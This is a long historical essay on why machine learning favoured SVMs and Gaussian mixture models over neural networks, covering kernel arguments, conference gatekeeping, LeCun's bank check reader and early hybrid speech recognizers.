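Many researchers worked with tables of measurements, where neighbouring columns have no special relationship for a convolutional network to exploit. *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) compared ten methods on 11 datasets of this kind, with about 50 columns on average, training on 5,000 examples at a time. According to FastML's *What is better*, boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, came first, ahead of both SVMs and neural networks. Random forests, another combination of trees, were close behind the boosted trees.

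A follow-up, *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions* (Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina, 2008), used larger problems, with between 761 and 685,569 columns. Each method was scored relative to the median, which counted as 1. Random forests averaged 1.010, neural networks 1.004 and SVMs 1.003. The neural networks had at most 32 hidden units, which is tiny by later standards. The SVMs were also limited, because ordinary kernel software couldn't handle some of the datasets. Caruana and colleagues used an approximate method instead and allowed 30 minutes for each setting.

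These comparisons came too late to influence anyone in the 1990s, but they help show whether the choice was reasonable. Switching from neural networks to SVMs for this sort of work would have made little difference in accuracy. Often the better alternative was a method that neither camp was promoting.

### The argument against local kernels

The most serious technical objection to SVMs at the time concerned tasks much harder than reading digits. With a Gaussian kernel, a training example influences the prediction mainly for inputs that closely resemble it, so Bengio and LeCun describe such an SVM as little more than a set of templates. If the right answer changes many times across the space of inputs, the SVM needs examples near all those changes, even when a simple rule describes them.

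They support this with a theorem that a sum of $k$ Gaussians of equal width can change sign at most $2k$ times along any straight line. If a wavy boundary crosses a line 19 times, the SVM needs at least ten support vectors, however regular the waves are. Some problems with yes-or-no inputs require far more. To decide whether a list of $d$ bits contains an even number of ones, a Gaussian SVM whose support vectors are possible inputs needs at least $2^{d-1}$ of them. For 20 bits that is 524,288, while a short program can solve the problem by counting the ones.

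Images pose a similar difficulty. A capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same position than with another U a few pixels away, so a template can easily pick the wrong letter. If a picture contains two small shapes that can each appear in 100 places, templates of the whole picture must cover 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations. A network that detects each shape separately has only 200 cases to check, and a convolutional network can use the same weights for a shape at every position.

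Supporters of kernel methods could reply with theorems showing that a Gaussian SVM can approximate any function. In a December talk, LeCun (2007) accepted the theorems but pointed out that they do not cover efficiency. An SVM that can learn anything in principle may still need more examples than anyone will ever collect.

Bengio and LeCun tested the argument on NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. They trained on 25 of the toys and tested on the other 25. The harder version showed the toys in varying positions against cluttered backgrounds and had 291,600 pairs of images for training.

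| Background | Gaussian SVM on raw pixels | Convolutional network | SVM on the network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.6% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Cluttered | 43.3% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

The result in the last column comes from training a convolutional network, removing its final layer and training an SVM on the outputs of the remaining layers. The SVM was a good classifier once a network had learned suitable features for it, but it had no way to learn those features itself.

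The 43.3% error rate overstates the weakness of SVMs in practice, because few vision researchers would have given one raw pixels from cluttered photographs. They designed features by hand first, and systems of that kind later won the first two ImageNet contests. Bengio and LeCun excluded hand-made features deliberately because they thought designing new ones for every task would take far too much human labour. The theorems are also narrower than the general claim, since they concern Gaussian kernels, and an approximate boundary with fewer twists may be good enough in practice.

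### The price of more examples

The dual problem compares every training example with every other. The full table of comparisons has 3.6 billion entries for the 60,000 digits of MNIST, and would have 1.44 trillion for the 1.2 million images later used to train AlexNet, or 400 times as many entries for 20 times as many images. The computation in one pass of network training grows only in proportion to the number of images.

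SVM researchers knew about this problem and found ways to reduce it, such as training on one portion of the data at a time. Burges mentions a method that could handle 110,000 examples, but describes problems with millions of support vectors as unsolved. Faster approximate methods existed by 2007, but Bengio and LeCun wrote that the computation needed for most kernel training still grew at least as fast as the square of the number of examples.

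Using an SVM could also be slow, because it compares each new input with all the support vectors. The ten classifiers that Cortes and Vapnik trained on 60,000 digits had about 18,000 support vectors in total, so classifying one digit would take roughly 14 million multiplications if the classifiers shared no support vectors. Burges reports a way to compress an SVM that made it 50 times faster and raised the error only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Training the SVM on the cluttered toys took the equivalent of 7.6 days on a one-gigahertz processor, compared with 4.1 days for the convolutional network.

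All of this mattered a great deal to anyone who expected datasets to keep growing, but it mattered little with 5,000 examples. In the late 1990s, a researcher could reasonably have given more weight to the data already available.

### One researcher and a whole field

Moving to SVMs was a sound decision for most individual researchers. The neural networks they gave up usually had only one or two hidden layers. Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that deeper networks often performed the same or worse, with convolutional networks as the main exception, and note that a network with one extremely large hidden layer can become a kernel machine. Researchers who switched from ordinary networks to SVMs were therefore replacing one shallow method with another that was easier to use.

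The case for support vector machines was much weaker in image research. LeNet-5 was already well ahead of the plain SVM in 1998. The virtual SVM closed that gap, but by 2003 a simple convolutional network was ahead again. By 2007, experiments on images of toys had shown a large advantage for convolutional networks on a harder task. LeCun's later complaint that the field ignored the evidence is fairer for the 2000s than for the 1990s.

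A choice can be right for each researcher and still be wrong for the field if nearly everyone makes it. Suppose each of 100 researchers has an independent 5% chance per year of making an important advance with kernel methods, but only a 1% chance with neural networks. Each does better by choosing kernel methods. If all 100 do so, the field has a 99.4% chance of at least one advance in kernel methods that year and no chance of one in neural networks. If ten of them work on neural networks instead, the chance of an advance in kernel methods falls to 99.0%, and the chance of one in neural networks rises to 9.6%.

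These numbers are invented, and the real field never became unanimous. But the example shows why the SVM's advantages can't justify neglecting the alternative. A field could have accepted every argument for the SVM and still kept a sizeable minority working on convolutional networks, with very little loss to kernel research. Individual researchers had little reason to join that minority, so its size depended heavily on what funders and conference reviewers would support.

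## Were neural network papers kept out of the main conferences?

According to the introduction to Simard and colleagues' 2003 paper on digit recognition, the organizers of NIPS pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Titles mentioning SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods, which approximate difficult probability calculations, were correlated with acceptance. The paper gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published the organizers' analysis. Platt, one of the paper's three authors, later chaired the conference, so he was probably well informed, but he and his co-authors were also arguing that neural networks deserved more attention.

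Without figures, we can't rule out that the correlation was trivial. Suppose 50 out of 500 submissions had the words in their titles, and reviewers accepted 12 of those 50 (24%) and 135 of the other 450 (30%). The correlation would be negative, but three more acceptances among the 50 would remove it, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

Even a large gap in acceptance rates would not prove prejudice, because the quality of the submissions may have differed. By 2000 neural networks were a standard tool among engineers, some of whom may have sent NIPS routine applications, while many of the people writing about SVMs were specialists developing a new method. For example, reviewers with no preference between the two methods might accept half of all strong papers and a fifth of all weak ones. If 30% of the neural network papers and 60% of the SVM papers were strong, these reviewers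 would accept 29% of the neural network papers and 38% of the SVM papers.

The correlation could also understate any prejudice. Authors who expected hostile reviewers might have submitted only their best neural network papers, or left "neural network" out of their titles.

Whatever caused the correlation, announcing it gave authors a reason to change their titles or topics. The announcement would have been hard to ignore for a doctoral student who needed two or three NIPS papers to get a job.

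### A satellite meeting in 2007

In 2007 the main NIPS conference in Vancouver ended on Thursday 6 December, and the workshops took place at the ski resort of Whistler over the next two days. NIPS's *Call for Workshop Proposals* (2007) set a deadline of 3 August for applications to run a workshop. Deep learning researchers met on the Thursday afternoon instead, from 2:00 to 5:30, between the conference and the workshops. NIPS advertised this "satellite meeting" on its website. Participants registered separately, but the meeting and the bus to Whistler afterwards were free.

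The organizers of NIPS had probably turned down a proposal for an ordinary workshop. The best evidence is that a reader asked why in a comment under a blog post from the time, *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*. The post offers a harmless explanation, that there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. No statement from the organizers confirms the refusal or gives a reason for it.

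Other subjects had similar trouble. In 2005 NIPS left out a workshop on open source software for machine learning, and its supporters came to Vancouver a day early to hold their own satellite workshop. NIPS accepted the workshop in 2006, as one of the organizers recalls in *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop* (2008). Few people would take the 2005 decision as evidence that NIPS was trying to keep out work on software.

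Deep learning soon had workshops at the main conferences too. ICML (2009), the field's other large conference, hosted one on learning features with deep networks, which Hinton and Bengio helped organize. NIPS held deep learning workshops in 2010 and 2011. The 2010 panel included Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, but also Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher, who argued for labelling training images in much more detail, according to an attendee's notes in *NIPS 2010* (2010). The page for the 2011 workshop, NeurIPS's *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, lists critiques of deep learning among the topics.

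### What the conferences did publish

The researchers who met in 2007 were excited about a way of training deep networks that Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh had published the year before. Hinton and his co-authors first trained the layers one at a time, without labels, to get around the fading error signal that hampered backpropagation in deep networks. The first layer learned to represent the training images well enough to generate similar ones. The second layer then learned from the first layer's outputs, and so on up the stack. This *pretraining* gave the network useful starting weights, and a final round of training with labels adjusted all the layers together.

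Journals and conferences published this work. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that funded much of it, lists the paper by Hinton, Osindero and Teh in the journal Neural Computation, a paper by Bengio and colleagues at NIPS in 2006, and one by Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Hinton at a smaller machine learning conference in 2007. Science, a highly selective journal, published another paper by Hinton and Salakhutdinov in 2006, with "neural networks" in the title. ICML accepted several deep learning papers over the next three years.

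These acceptances show that neural network papers were not banned, but reviewers may still have held them to a higher standard than papers on other methods. The accepted papers also came from unusually well-known researchers, and an unknown student with the same results might have fared worse.

AlexNet did not need pretraining and started from small random weights. In 2017 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reprinted their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a new prologue, in which they wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. The 2006 work on pretraining therefore contributed less to AlexNet's design than to the interest in deep networks that preceded AlexNet. It gave reviewers something new to accept and students a reason to think the field was active again.

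### The Canadian programme

Many of these researchers belonged to Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed it in 2004 (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton directed it until 2013. Its early members included LeCun and Andrew Ng, and 28 people took part in its first summer school in 2005.

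About 15 people, including biologists, engineers and computer scientists, came to the Vancouver meeting where the group asked for funding. CIFAR gave the programme about $10 million over ten years. Divided equally among 15 people, that would be about $67,000 each per year, enough for travel and perhaps one student. The money mattered mostly because it brought together people from different cities who had few colleagues nearby with the same interest.

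Hinton and LeCun were professors at large universities, and Simard and Platt worked at Microsoft, so they were not outcasts dependent on one grant. Hinton also received the Herzberg Gold Medal, one of Canada's highest scientific honours, in 2010, two years before AlexNet, according to CIFAR's short biography *Geoffrey Hinton*. Still, a programme of this size could support only a few dozen people, while thousands attended the main conferences.

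### LeCun's letter to CVPR

The most detailed complaint about reviewers came in 2012, when LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. The paper was about scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel in a photograph as road, sky, building and so on.

Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012), in *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, handled this by running the same convolutional network over several copies of the photograph at different sizes. On the small copies, the network's filters cover a large part of the scene. A separate procedure divides the photograph into small segments and repeatedly merges neighbouring ones, so each pixel belongs to a series of larger and larger segments. A second, smaller network then estimates what proportion $d_a$ of each segment belongs to each category $a$, and the program computes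 the segment's impurity:

$$S = -\sum_a d_a \ln d_a$$

A segment that is all road has an impurity of 0. One that is 90% road and 10% car has an impurity of about 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Each pixel takes its label from the purest segment that contains it. This lets the program label a whole car as one object without including the road beneath it.

The system set accuracy records on three standard datasets, with 8, 33 and 170 categories. It labelled a small photograph in under a second on an ordinary processor, about ten times faster than competing methods.

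In the letter, which soon circulated online, LeCun told the organizers of CVPR that the scores were so low and the reviews so poor that he could not write a polite reply. He complained that the reviewers had even treated learning all the features, rather than designing any by hand, as a weakness. He called the experience demoralizing for his students and said he would stop submitting to vision conferences.

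The letter gives only LeCun's side. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their 2017 prologue that a paper, apparently the same one, was rejected because it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". LeCun had withdrawn the paper before the final decision, but their account of the objection fits his.

The objection had some merit. Many vision researchers wanted to understand why a system worked, and a network's learned weights don't explain much. One of them told Cardon and colleagues that the audience for AlexNet in October 2012 consisted of people who expected to be able to justify every feature they used. But "no insight" was a harsh verdict on the scene-parsing paper, because it also contained a segment-selection method that anyone could combine with hand-designed features.

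The dispute hardly delayed the work. Farabet and his co-authors had put the paper online in February 2012, and it appeared at ICML in Edinburgh in June, the same month as CVPR. But they lost a chance to present it to the vision researchers who most needed convincing.

CVPR did accept some papers on neural networks. In 2009 it published a paper from LeCun's own group on learned features, and in 2012 it published one by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber that combined several convolutional networks to classify images. By June 2013 LeCun was back at a CVPR event, presenting slides titled *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*.

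Authors in other areas also complained about reviews. *Analysis of Reviews for CVPR 2012*, by Khosla, Hoiem and Belongie, found that authors considered a noticeable number of that year's reviews to be of low quality. In *An ICML reject*, one of the developers of Searn, a method for predicting structured outputs such as sentences, describes how ICML conditionally accepted and then rejected their paper, although Searn had outperformed every method they compared it with and came with a theoretical guarantee. Analytics India Magazine reported that NeurIPS rejected one of LeCun's papers in 2021, when nobody could have blamed a prejudice against neural networks.

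### A new conference

Within a year of the letter, LeCun and Bengio had founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A *representation* is the set of features that a program uses to describe its data, such as the strokes in a digit. ICLR's *Call for Papers* says the conference was started because people interested in learning such features, whether for images, speech or language, lacked a "common venue". It contains no complaint about rejected papers, and it even lists kernel learning as a welcome topic.

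ICLR reviewed papers differently from other conferences. LeCun had earlier proposed that computer scientists publish their papers online immediately, and that groups of reviewers then choose which ones to evaluate in public. ICLR adopted a milder version. Authors posted their papers on arXiv by 15 January 2013. The organizers then appointed anonymous reviewers and published the reviews, and anyone else could comment under their own name. Authors could reply and revise their papers as often as they liked. If the organizers rejected a paper, the authors could submit it elsewhere, but the reviews stayed online.

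Under such a system, a reviewer who dismissed a paper for using a neural network would have to do so in public, and an author would not have to wait months to share a result. Reviewers can still come under pressure when reviews are published, however. During reviewing for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the conference's software and released the names of many reviewers and authors. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and the organizers reset the scores.

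ICLR came too late to explain AlexNet's success. Its first submission deadline was three months after the ImageNet result, and it first met in Arizona in May 2013, when the argument over neural networks in vision was largely over.

### How much of a rejection is luck?

In 2014 the two programme chairs of NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was. One of them was Corinna Cortes, who had helped to develop the SVM. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees that did not see each other's decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

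| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, roughly a quarter. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, that share would have been about 24%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

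To find out where the disagreement came from, they split every reviewer's score into parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$. The term $f_i$ is the part of the score common to all the paper's reviewers, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer was in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After correcting for generosity, the common part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

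The scores also predicted influence poorly. Among accepted papers, they had no significant correlation with later citations. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

These results make it risky to infer much from a single rejection. A good paper could easily be rejected by CVPR and accepted by ICML without prejudice at either conference. But the experiment would not have detected a prejudice that most reviewers shared. If every reviewer took two points off a paper for using a neural network, those points would count as part of $f_i$, as though the paper were worse. Both committees would then tend to reject it, and the reviewing would look consistent. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that random mistakes may be preferable to systematic ones, which can cause one type of paper to be rejected every time.

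Luck is therefore a reasonable explanation for what happened to the scene-parsing paper, but it doesn't explain a low acceptance rate across a whole topic well. This makes the report from 2000 potentially the most important evidence of gatekeeping, although it is also the least well documented.

### Delayed papers and missing papers

Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and many do. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 of them had appeared in other venues. Simard and his co-authors published their convolutional network at a conference on document analysis, where anyone could find it and build on it.

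If a good paper normally has a 50% chance of acceptance at each submission and prejudice halves this to 25%, authors who keep trying will need four attempts on average instead of two. Each round of reviewing takes about three months, with some waiting between deadlines, so the prejudice delays publication by six months to a year. That delay is unpleasant, but short compared with the 14 years between LeCun's digit network of 1998 and AlexNet.

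The effect is more serious if people give up. If authors abandon a topic after two rejections, one in four will leave when the chance of acceptance is 50%, and 56% will leave when it is 25%. Hinton and LeCun had secure jobs and could keep going. When a student left for kernel methods, the field lost all their future work on neural networks, and there would be no rejected manuscripts as evidence of that loss.

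From 2006 onwards, gatekeeping probably did little more than delay papers and keep them from the best audience. Neural network researchers could publish in prominent places, and the refusals on record denied them only an official workshop slot and a place at CVPR. The years from about 1998 to 2005 are harder to judge. Few people submitted work on convolutional networks to NIPS, perhaps partly because they feared the reviewers. But SVMs had real advantages, and Simard and his co-authors thought convolutional networks were unpopular with engineers because they were complicated to program. If reviewers substantially reduced the amount of work on neural networks, they did so mainly in those years, by discouraging people from starting it.

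## What did the bank check readers of the 1990s show?

While researchers at the machine learning conferences were turning to kernels, American banks were starting to rely on a convolutional network. LeCun's group at Bell Labs had made it the core of a system that read the amounts on checks. NCR, which AT&T had recently bought, made machines that photographed and sorted checks for banks, but people still had to type in the amount from each picture.

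A check gives its amount twice, once in figures and once in words, and the system read only the figures. On a personal check, the figures are easy to find but usually handwritten. On a business check, they are usually printed, but they can be almost anywhere and are easy to confuse with the date or check number. According to the 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues, an automatic reader was worth the money to a bank once it could read half of all checks correctly, misread less than 1% and leave the rest to people.

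The check readers needed the option of leaving some checks to people. A network that misreads 1% of digits, roughly LeNet-5's error rate on MNIST, would get about 5% of five-digit amounts wrong if its errors were independent.

### From a picture to an amount

The program first picks out rectangular areas that might contain the amount. It gives each area a penalty, which is low if the area's position, size and shape look right. The program then cuts the ink into pieces, partly by dropping lines from the top of the image. A line that hits ink slides along the ink's outline until it can go no lower, then cuts straight down, which can separate two touching zeros.

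A piece of ink may be a whole character or part of one, so at this stage the program considers every way of joining neighbouring pieces. Eight pieces can be grouped in 128 ways, but these groupings contain only 36 different segments, so the network has to run only 36 times. It gives each segment 96 penalties, one for each of 95 letters, digits and symbols, and one for rubbish such as half a digit.

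The result is a graph in which every path from left to right is one possible reading. A grammar removes readings that aren't valid amounts, and the program chooses the remaining path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose someone writes 45 but lifts the pen in the middle of the 4, leaving three pieces of ink. With invented penalties, and ignoring all other readings, the choice might look like this:

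| How the pieces are grouped | Reading | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First two together, third alone | 45 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| All three separate | 615 | 2.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 3.2 |
| First alone, last two together | 68 | 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.5 |

The program picks 45. To decide whether to trust this answer, it compares the best total $C_{\text{best}}$ with the totals $C_k$ of all the readings:

$$p = \frac{e^{-C_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_k e^{-C_k}}$$

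Here the confidence $p$ is about 92%. If the 4 were so badly written that its penalty rose from 0.2 to 2.2, the system would still choose 45, but with a confidence of only 62%. A bank that required 90% would send that check to a person.

### Training the whole chain

The group first trained the network on 500,000 images of single characters, plus distorted copies. They then added characters that the program had cut out of real checks and that people had labelled. Labelling these pieces is slow and often ambiguous. For example, the right half of a broken 4 could count as a 1 or as rubbish.

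Joint training avoids this problem because it needs only the correct amount for the whole check. It minimizes

$$E = C_{\text{correct}} + \ln \sum_k e^{-C_k}$$

which is small when the correct reading has a much lower penalty than its rivals. The rate at which $E$ changes with any one penalty has a simple form. It is 1 if the correct reading uses that penalty and 0 if it doesn't, minus the combined probability of all the readings that use it.

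In the example, this rate is 1 − 0.924 = 0.076 for the 4, so training lowers its penalty. For the false 6 it is −0.076, so training raises that penalty. The 5 appears in both 45 and 615, so its rate is only 0.007. Backpropagation then carries these rates into the network's weights. The network learns that the first piece of ink is not a 6, although nobody has labelled that piece.

Joint training helped the check reader only slightly, because the group applied it to a small part of the system. It helped more in their program for reading handwriting on pen computers, where adjusting all the weights jointly reduced the share of misread words from 4.6% to 3.2%.

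### How well did it read?

*Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, reports the result for a realistic mixture of checks. The 1998 paper adds a test on 646 business checks that the program had classified as machine-printed.

| System and test | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system, business and personal checks | 50% | 49% | 1% |
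| Previous system, printed business checks | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| New system, printed business checks | 82% | 17% | 1% |

The error rate is the same in every row, presumably because the group set the confidence threshold to produce it, so the number of checks left for people is a more useful comparison. The new system nearly halved that number on printed business checks. On the mixed checks, it only just reached the level banks required.

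These results provide less evidence about neural networks than they might seem to. The largest improvement was on printed characters, and neither paper gives a separate result for handwriting. The previous system seems to have used a neural network too, since the 1998 paper attributes the improvement partly to a bigger network with more training data. The paper also credits better use of the grammar and easier adjustment of hand-written rules, but it doesn't measure how much each change contributed. In 1995 outside companies found the system better than other commercial check readers, but the paper gives no figures for that test.

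Accounts of when banks began using the system differ. The 1998 paper says that NCR's machines had been reading checks in several US banks since June 1996. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet's *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* dates an earlier version, built into cash machines, to 1993. In a Twitter thread reproduced in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, LeCun dates the first cash machines with the system to about a year later, at the French bank Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne, and wider use in banks to 1995.

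The volume of checks is also uncertain. The 1998 paper gives it as millions per month in the introduction but millions per day in the abstract and results. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet say the system was reading over 10% of all US checks by the late 1990s. Understanding AI quotes a similar figure from a book by the journalist Cade Metz, while Fortune (2025) gives 10% to 20%. A tenth of US checks was roughly 20 million a day in 2001, so these shares fit only the daily figure. It is unclear whether they include the checks that the system passed on to people.

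Even by the lowest of these figures, the check reader was a successful product, and it ran on ordinary 1990s equipment. Its network had about 401,000 connections, so scoring 36 segments would take around 14 million multiplications. The SVM of Cortes and Vapnik needed about as many for a single digit. The first cash machines ran the network on one signal-processing board. The training problem was not convex, but training reliably found weights good enough for a bank, and the 1998 paper already played down the danger of local minima.

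### The break-up of AT&T

In 1996 AT&T split into three companies. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned their work into a product went to Lucent, and the business that sold it went to NCR. LeCun told Mitchell that the split ended the project and left him depressed, because he was very proud of the system and could no longer work on it.

Three of the 1998 paper's four authors still worked together after the break-up. LeCun says in *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research* that he led the department from early 1996 to early 2002, and its members included Léon Bottou and Patrick Haffner. They had lost their engineers and customers, but they could have tried convolutional networks on something else. LeCun turned to image compression instead. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* quotes him as saying that people who clung to neural networks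 were sometimes seen as "marginal crazy people".

Patents gave LeCun another reason to stop. He says that AT&T's lawyers assigned both patents on convolutional networks to NCR, where nobody knew what a convolutional network was. Public records confirm the transfer of only one, Denker, Howard and colleagues' *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning neural network for character recognition* (1991), whose Google Patents record lists a transfer to NCR. The record for the second patent, also by Denker and colleagues, lists no such transfer and shows that the patent expired for a fee-related reason.

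The patent NCR received covers a design with separate averaging layers, like those in LeNet-5, so LeCun had some reason to worry. But he went back to convolutional networks in 2002, years before the patent expired, and nobody at NCR objected. Microsoft was also using them by then. The patent may have discouraged LeCun for a few years, but there is little sign that it stopped anyone else.

### Who could build another one?

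Convolutional networks were hard to program. In 1987 LeCun and Bottou had to write their own neural network software, including an interpreter for the language that controlled it. According to Summify's summary of an interview with LeCun, laboratories also used different kinds of computers and, before the internet, had no easy way to share code.

By 1998, lack of access to AT&T's code was a weaker excuse for not reproducing LeNet-5. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" described the network layer by layer, explained the training tricks in appendices and gave a web address for downloading MNIST. A determined outsider could have rebuilt the network from the paper.

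Several companies later used convolutional networks. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet say the check reader's success led Microsoft to use them to read text, including Arabic and Chinese. NEC used them to estimate the age and gender of customers in Japanese supermarkets, and Google used them to find faces and license plates in Street View so it could hide them.

The method seems to have reached Microsoft and NEC partly through people from Bell Labs. Patrice Simard, who led Microsoft's work on the simpler convolutional network of 2003, had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Bottou, Vapnik and two other members of LeCun's department later moved to NEC. France Télécom's face detector may be an exception. If building these networks took experience that a paper couldn't easily convey, they would have spread more slowly because few people had it, and LeCun's years away from the subject would have held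 back more than his own research.

Academic researchers had plenty of chances to hear about the check reader. *Global Training of Document Processing Systems Using Graph Transformer Networks* presented it at CVPR in 1997. LeCun withdrew his scene-parsing paper from the same conference in 2012. He told Mitchell that most of the computer vision community still had no idea at that point what a convolutional network was.

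That suggests indifference, but the papers also made the convolutional network easy to overlook. Their main subject was how to train a chain of modules together, and the network was only one of those modules. A vision researcher could reasonably have regarded the papers as work on document processing.

### From checks to photographs

Reading checks was also much easier than recognizing objects in photographs. The check reader's network processed one character at a time, scaled to a standard size and centred in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The system had half a million labelled examples, a grammar to rule out impossible answers and people to handle the hard cases. According to LeCun's 2013 slides, AlexNet needed 832 million multiplications per image, about 2,000 times as many as the check reader's network needed per character.

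LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet later compared the old design with a newer one on photographs from Caltech-101, which covers 101 kinds of object, using only 30 training images per category. The old network passed each unit's sum through a smooth curve and averaged neighbouring results. The newer one also removed minus signs (*rectification*) and adjusted each value relative to its neighbours (*normalization*). The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

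| Starting weights | Traditional design | With rectification and normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Pretrained without labels | 32.0% | 65.5% |

So the success with checks would not have carried over directly to photographs, at least not with so few labels. A researcher who tried the traditional design on photographs in 1998 would probably have been disappointed, and vision researchers were right not to take the check reader as proof that the design would work for them.

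But the two small changes more than doubled the accuracy without additional labels, while pretraining added at most a few points. Neither change required a new kind of computer, although we can't tell from the experiment how long the improved network would have taken to train in 1998. Someone might have found the changes earlier if more people had been trying to adapt convolutional networks to photographs.

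Even with both changes and pretraining, the network only matched a popular SVM that used hand-designed features. That result might have kept a few more researchers interested in neural networks, but it would hardly have won over the field as AlexNet did.

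## Why did speech recognition keep Gaussian mixture models so long?

Speech researchers in the 1990s had plenty of labelled data, unlike vision researchers, who had no large collection of labelled photographs. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored evaluations in which groups could train on the same transcribed recordings and then had to transcribe the same test recordings. Some groups entered neural networks from about 1990, but until about 2011 nearly all the best recognizers relied on *Gaussian mixture models* (GMMs), which are sums of bell-shaped distributions.

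The appeal of convex training doesn't explain why speech recognition kept Gaussian mixture models so long. Expectation-maximization, the usual way to train them, can get stuck in a solution that isn't the best one, just as neural network training can.

### The standard recognizer

A speech recognizer cuts a recording into overlapping slices called *frames*. A typical frame covers 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech produces about 100 frames. The recognizer summarizes each frame in a few dozen numbers, often 39, which describe the mix of frequencies and how quickly it is changing.

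A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) represents a word as a chain of phonetic states. The word "four" might have three states for the beginning, middle and end of the "f", and three more for each sound after it. At every frame the model either stays where it is or moves to the next state, so the same chain fits slow and fast speech. The recognizer looks for the path through the states with the highest score:

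$$\text{score} = \prod_t P(q_t \mid q_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid q_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state at frame $t$ and $x_t$ is the list of numbers describing that frame. The first factor is the probability of staying in the same state or moving to another, and the second measures how well the sound fits the state. A separate language model adds the probability of the words, so "recognize speech" scores higher than "wreck a nice beach".

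The GMM supplies the second factor:

$$p(x \mid q) = \sum_m c_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \sigma_m^2)$$

Each term is a bell-shaped distribution centred on $\mu_m$, one typical version of the sound, and $c_m$ is that distribution's share of the total. One distribution might cover a deep voice and another a high one.

Large systems needed many Gaussians because a sound's pronunciation depends on the sounds around it. The "t" in "two", for example, differs slightly from the "t" in "street". Recognizers therefore had separate states for each *triphone*, a sound in a particular context, and merged similar states. One GMM system for telephone calls had 9,304 merged states with 40 Gaussians each, or about 372,000 in total.

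### Putting a network in its place

A *hybrid recognizer* keeps the HMM but replaces the GMM with a neural network. The network takes in the sound and gives the probability of each state, $P(q \mid x)$. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\frac{p(x \mid q)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)}$$

The recognizer divides the network's output for state $q$ by $P(q)$, the proportion of training frames that belong to that state. The result still contains the unknown $p(x)$, but $p(x)$ is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which path scores highest.

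Suppose a frame comes from the faint "f" at the start of "four", and the network gives these invented probabilities:

| State | Network's probability | Share of training frames | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| "f" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |
| "s" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Silence has the highest probability, partly because recordings contain so much of it. Dividing each sound's probability by its frequency in the recordings makes "f" score five times as high as silence. The HMM and the language model already reflect how common each sound is, so without the division the recognizer would count it twice. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) notes that the division has little effect on some tasks but can matter when there are many frames of silence.

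Networks were attractive mainly because they could use several frames at once. Most GMM systems needed roughly uncorrelated inputs, but neighbouring frames of speech are strongly correlated, so GMMs gained much less from extra frames.

### The hybrids of the 1990s

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan developed this approach around 1990. In *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (1994), Renals, Morgan and colleagues explained how to build such a system. They tested it on Resource Management, a DARPA collection of read sentences, and concluded that adding a network improved a state-of-the-art HMM recognizer.

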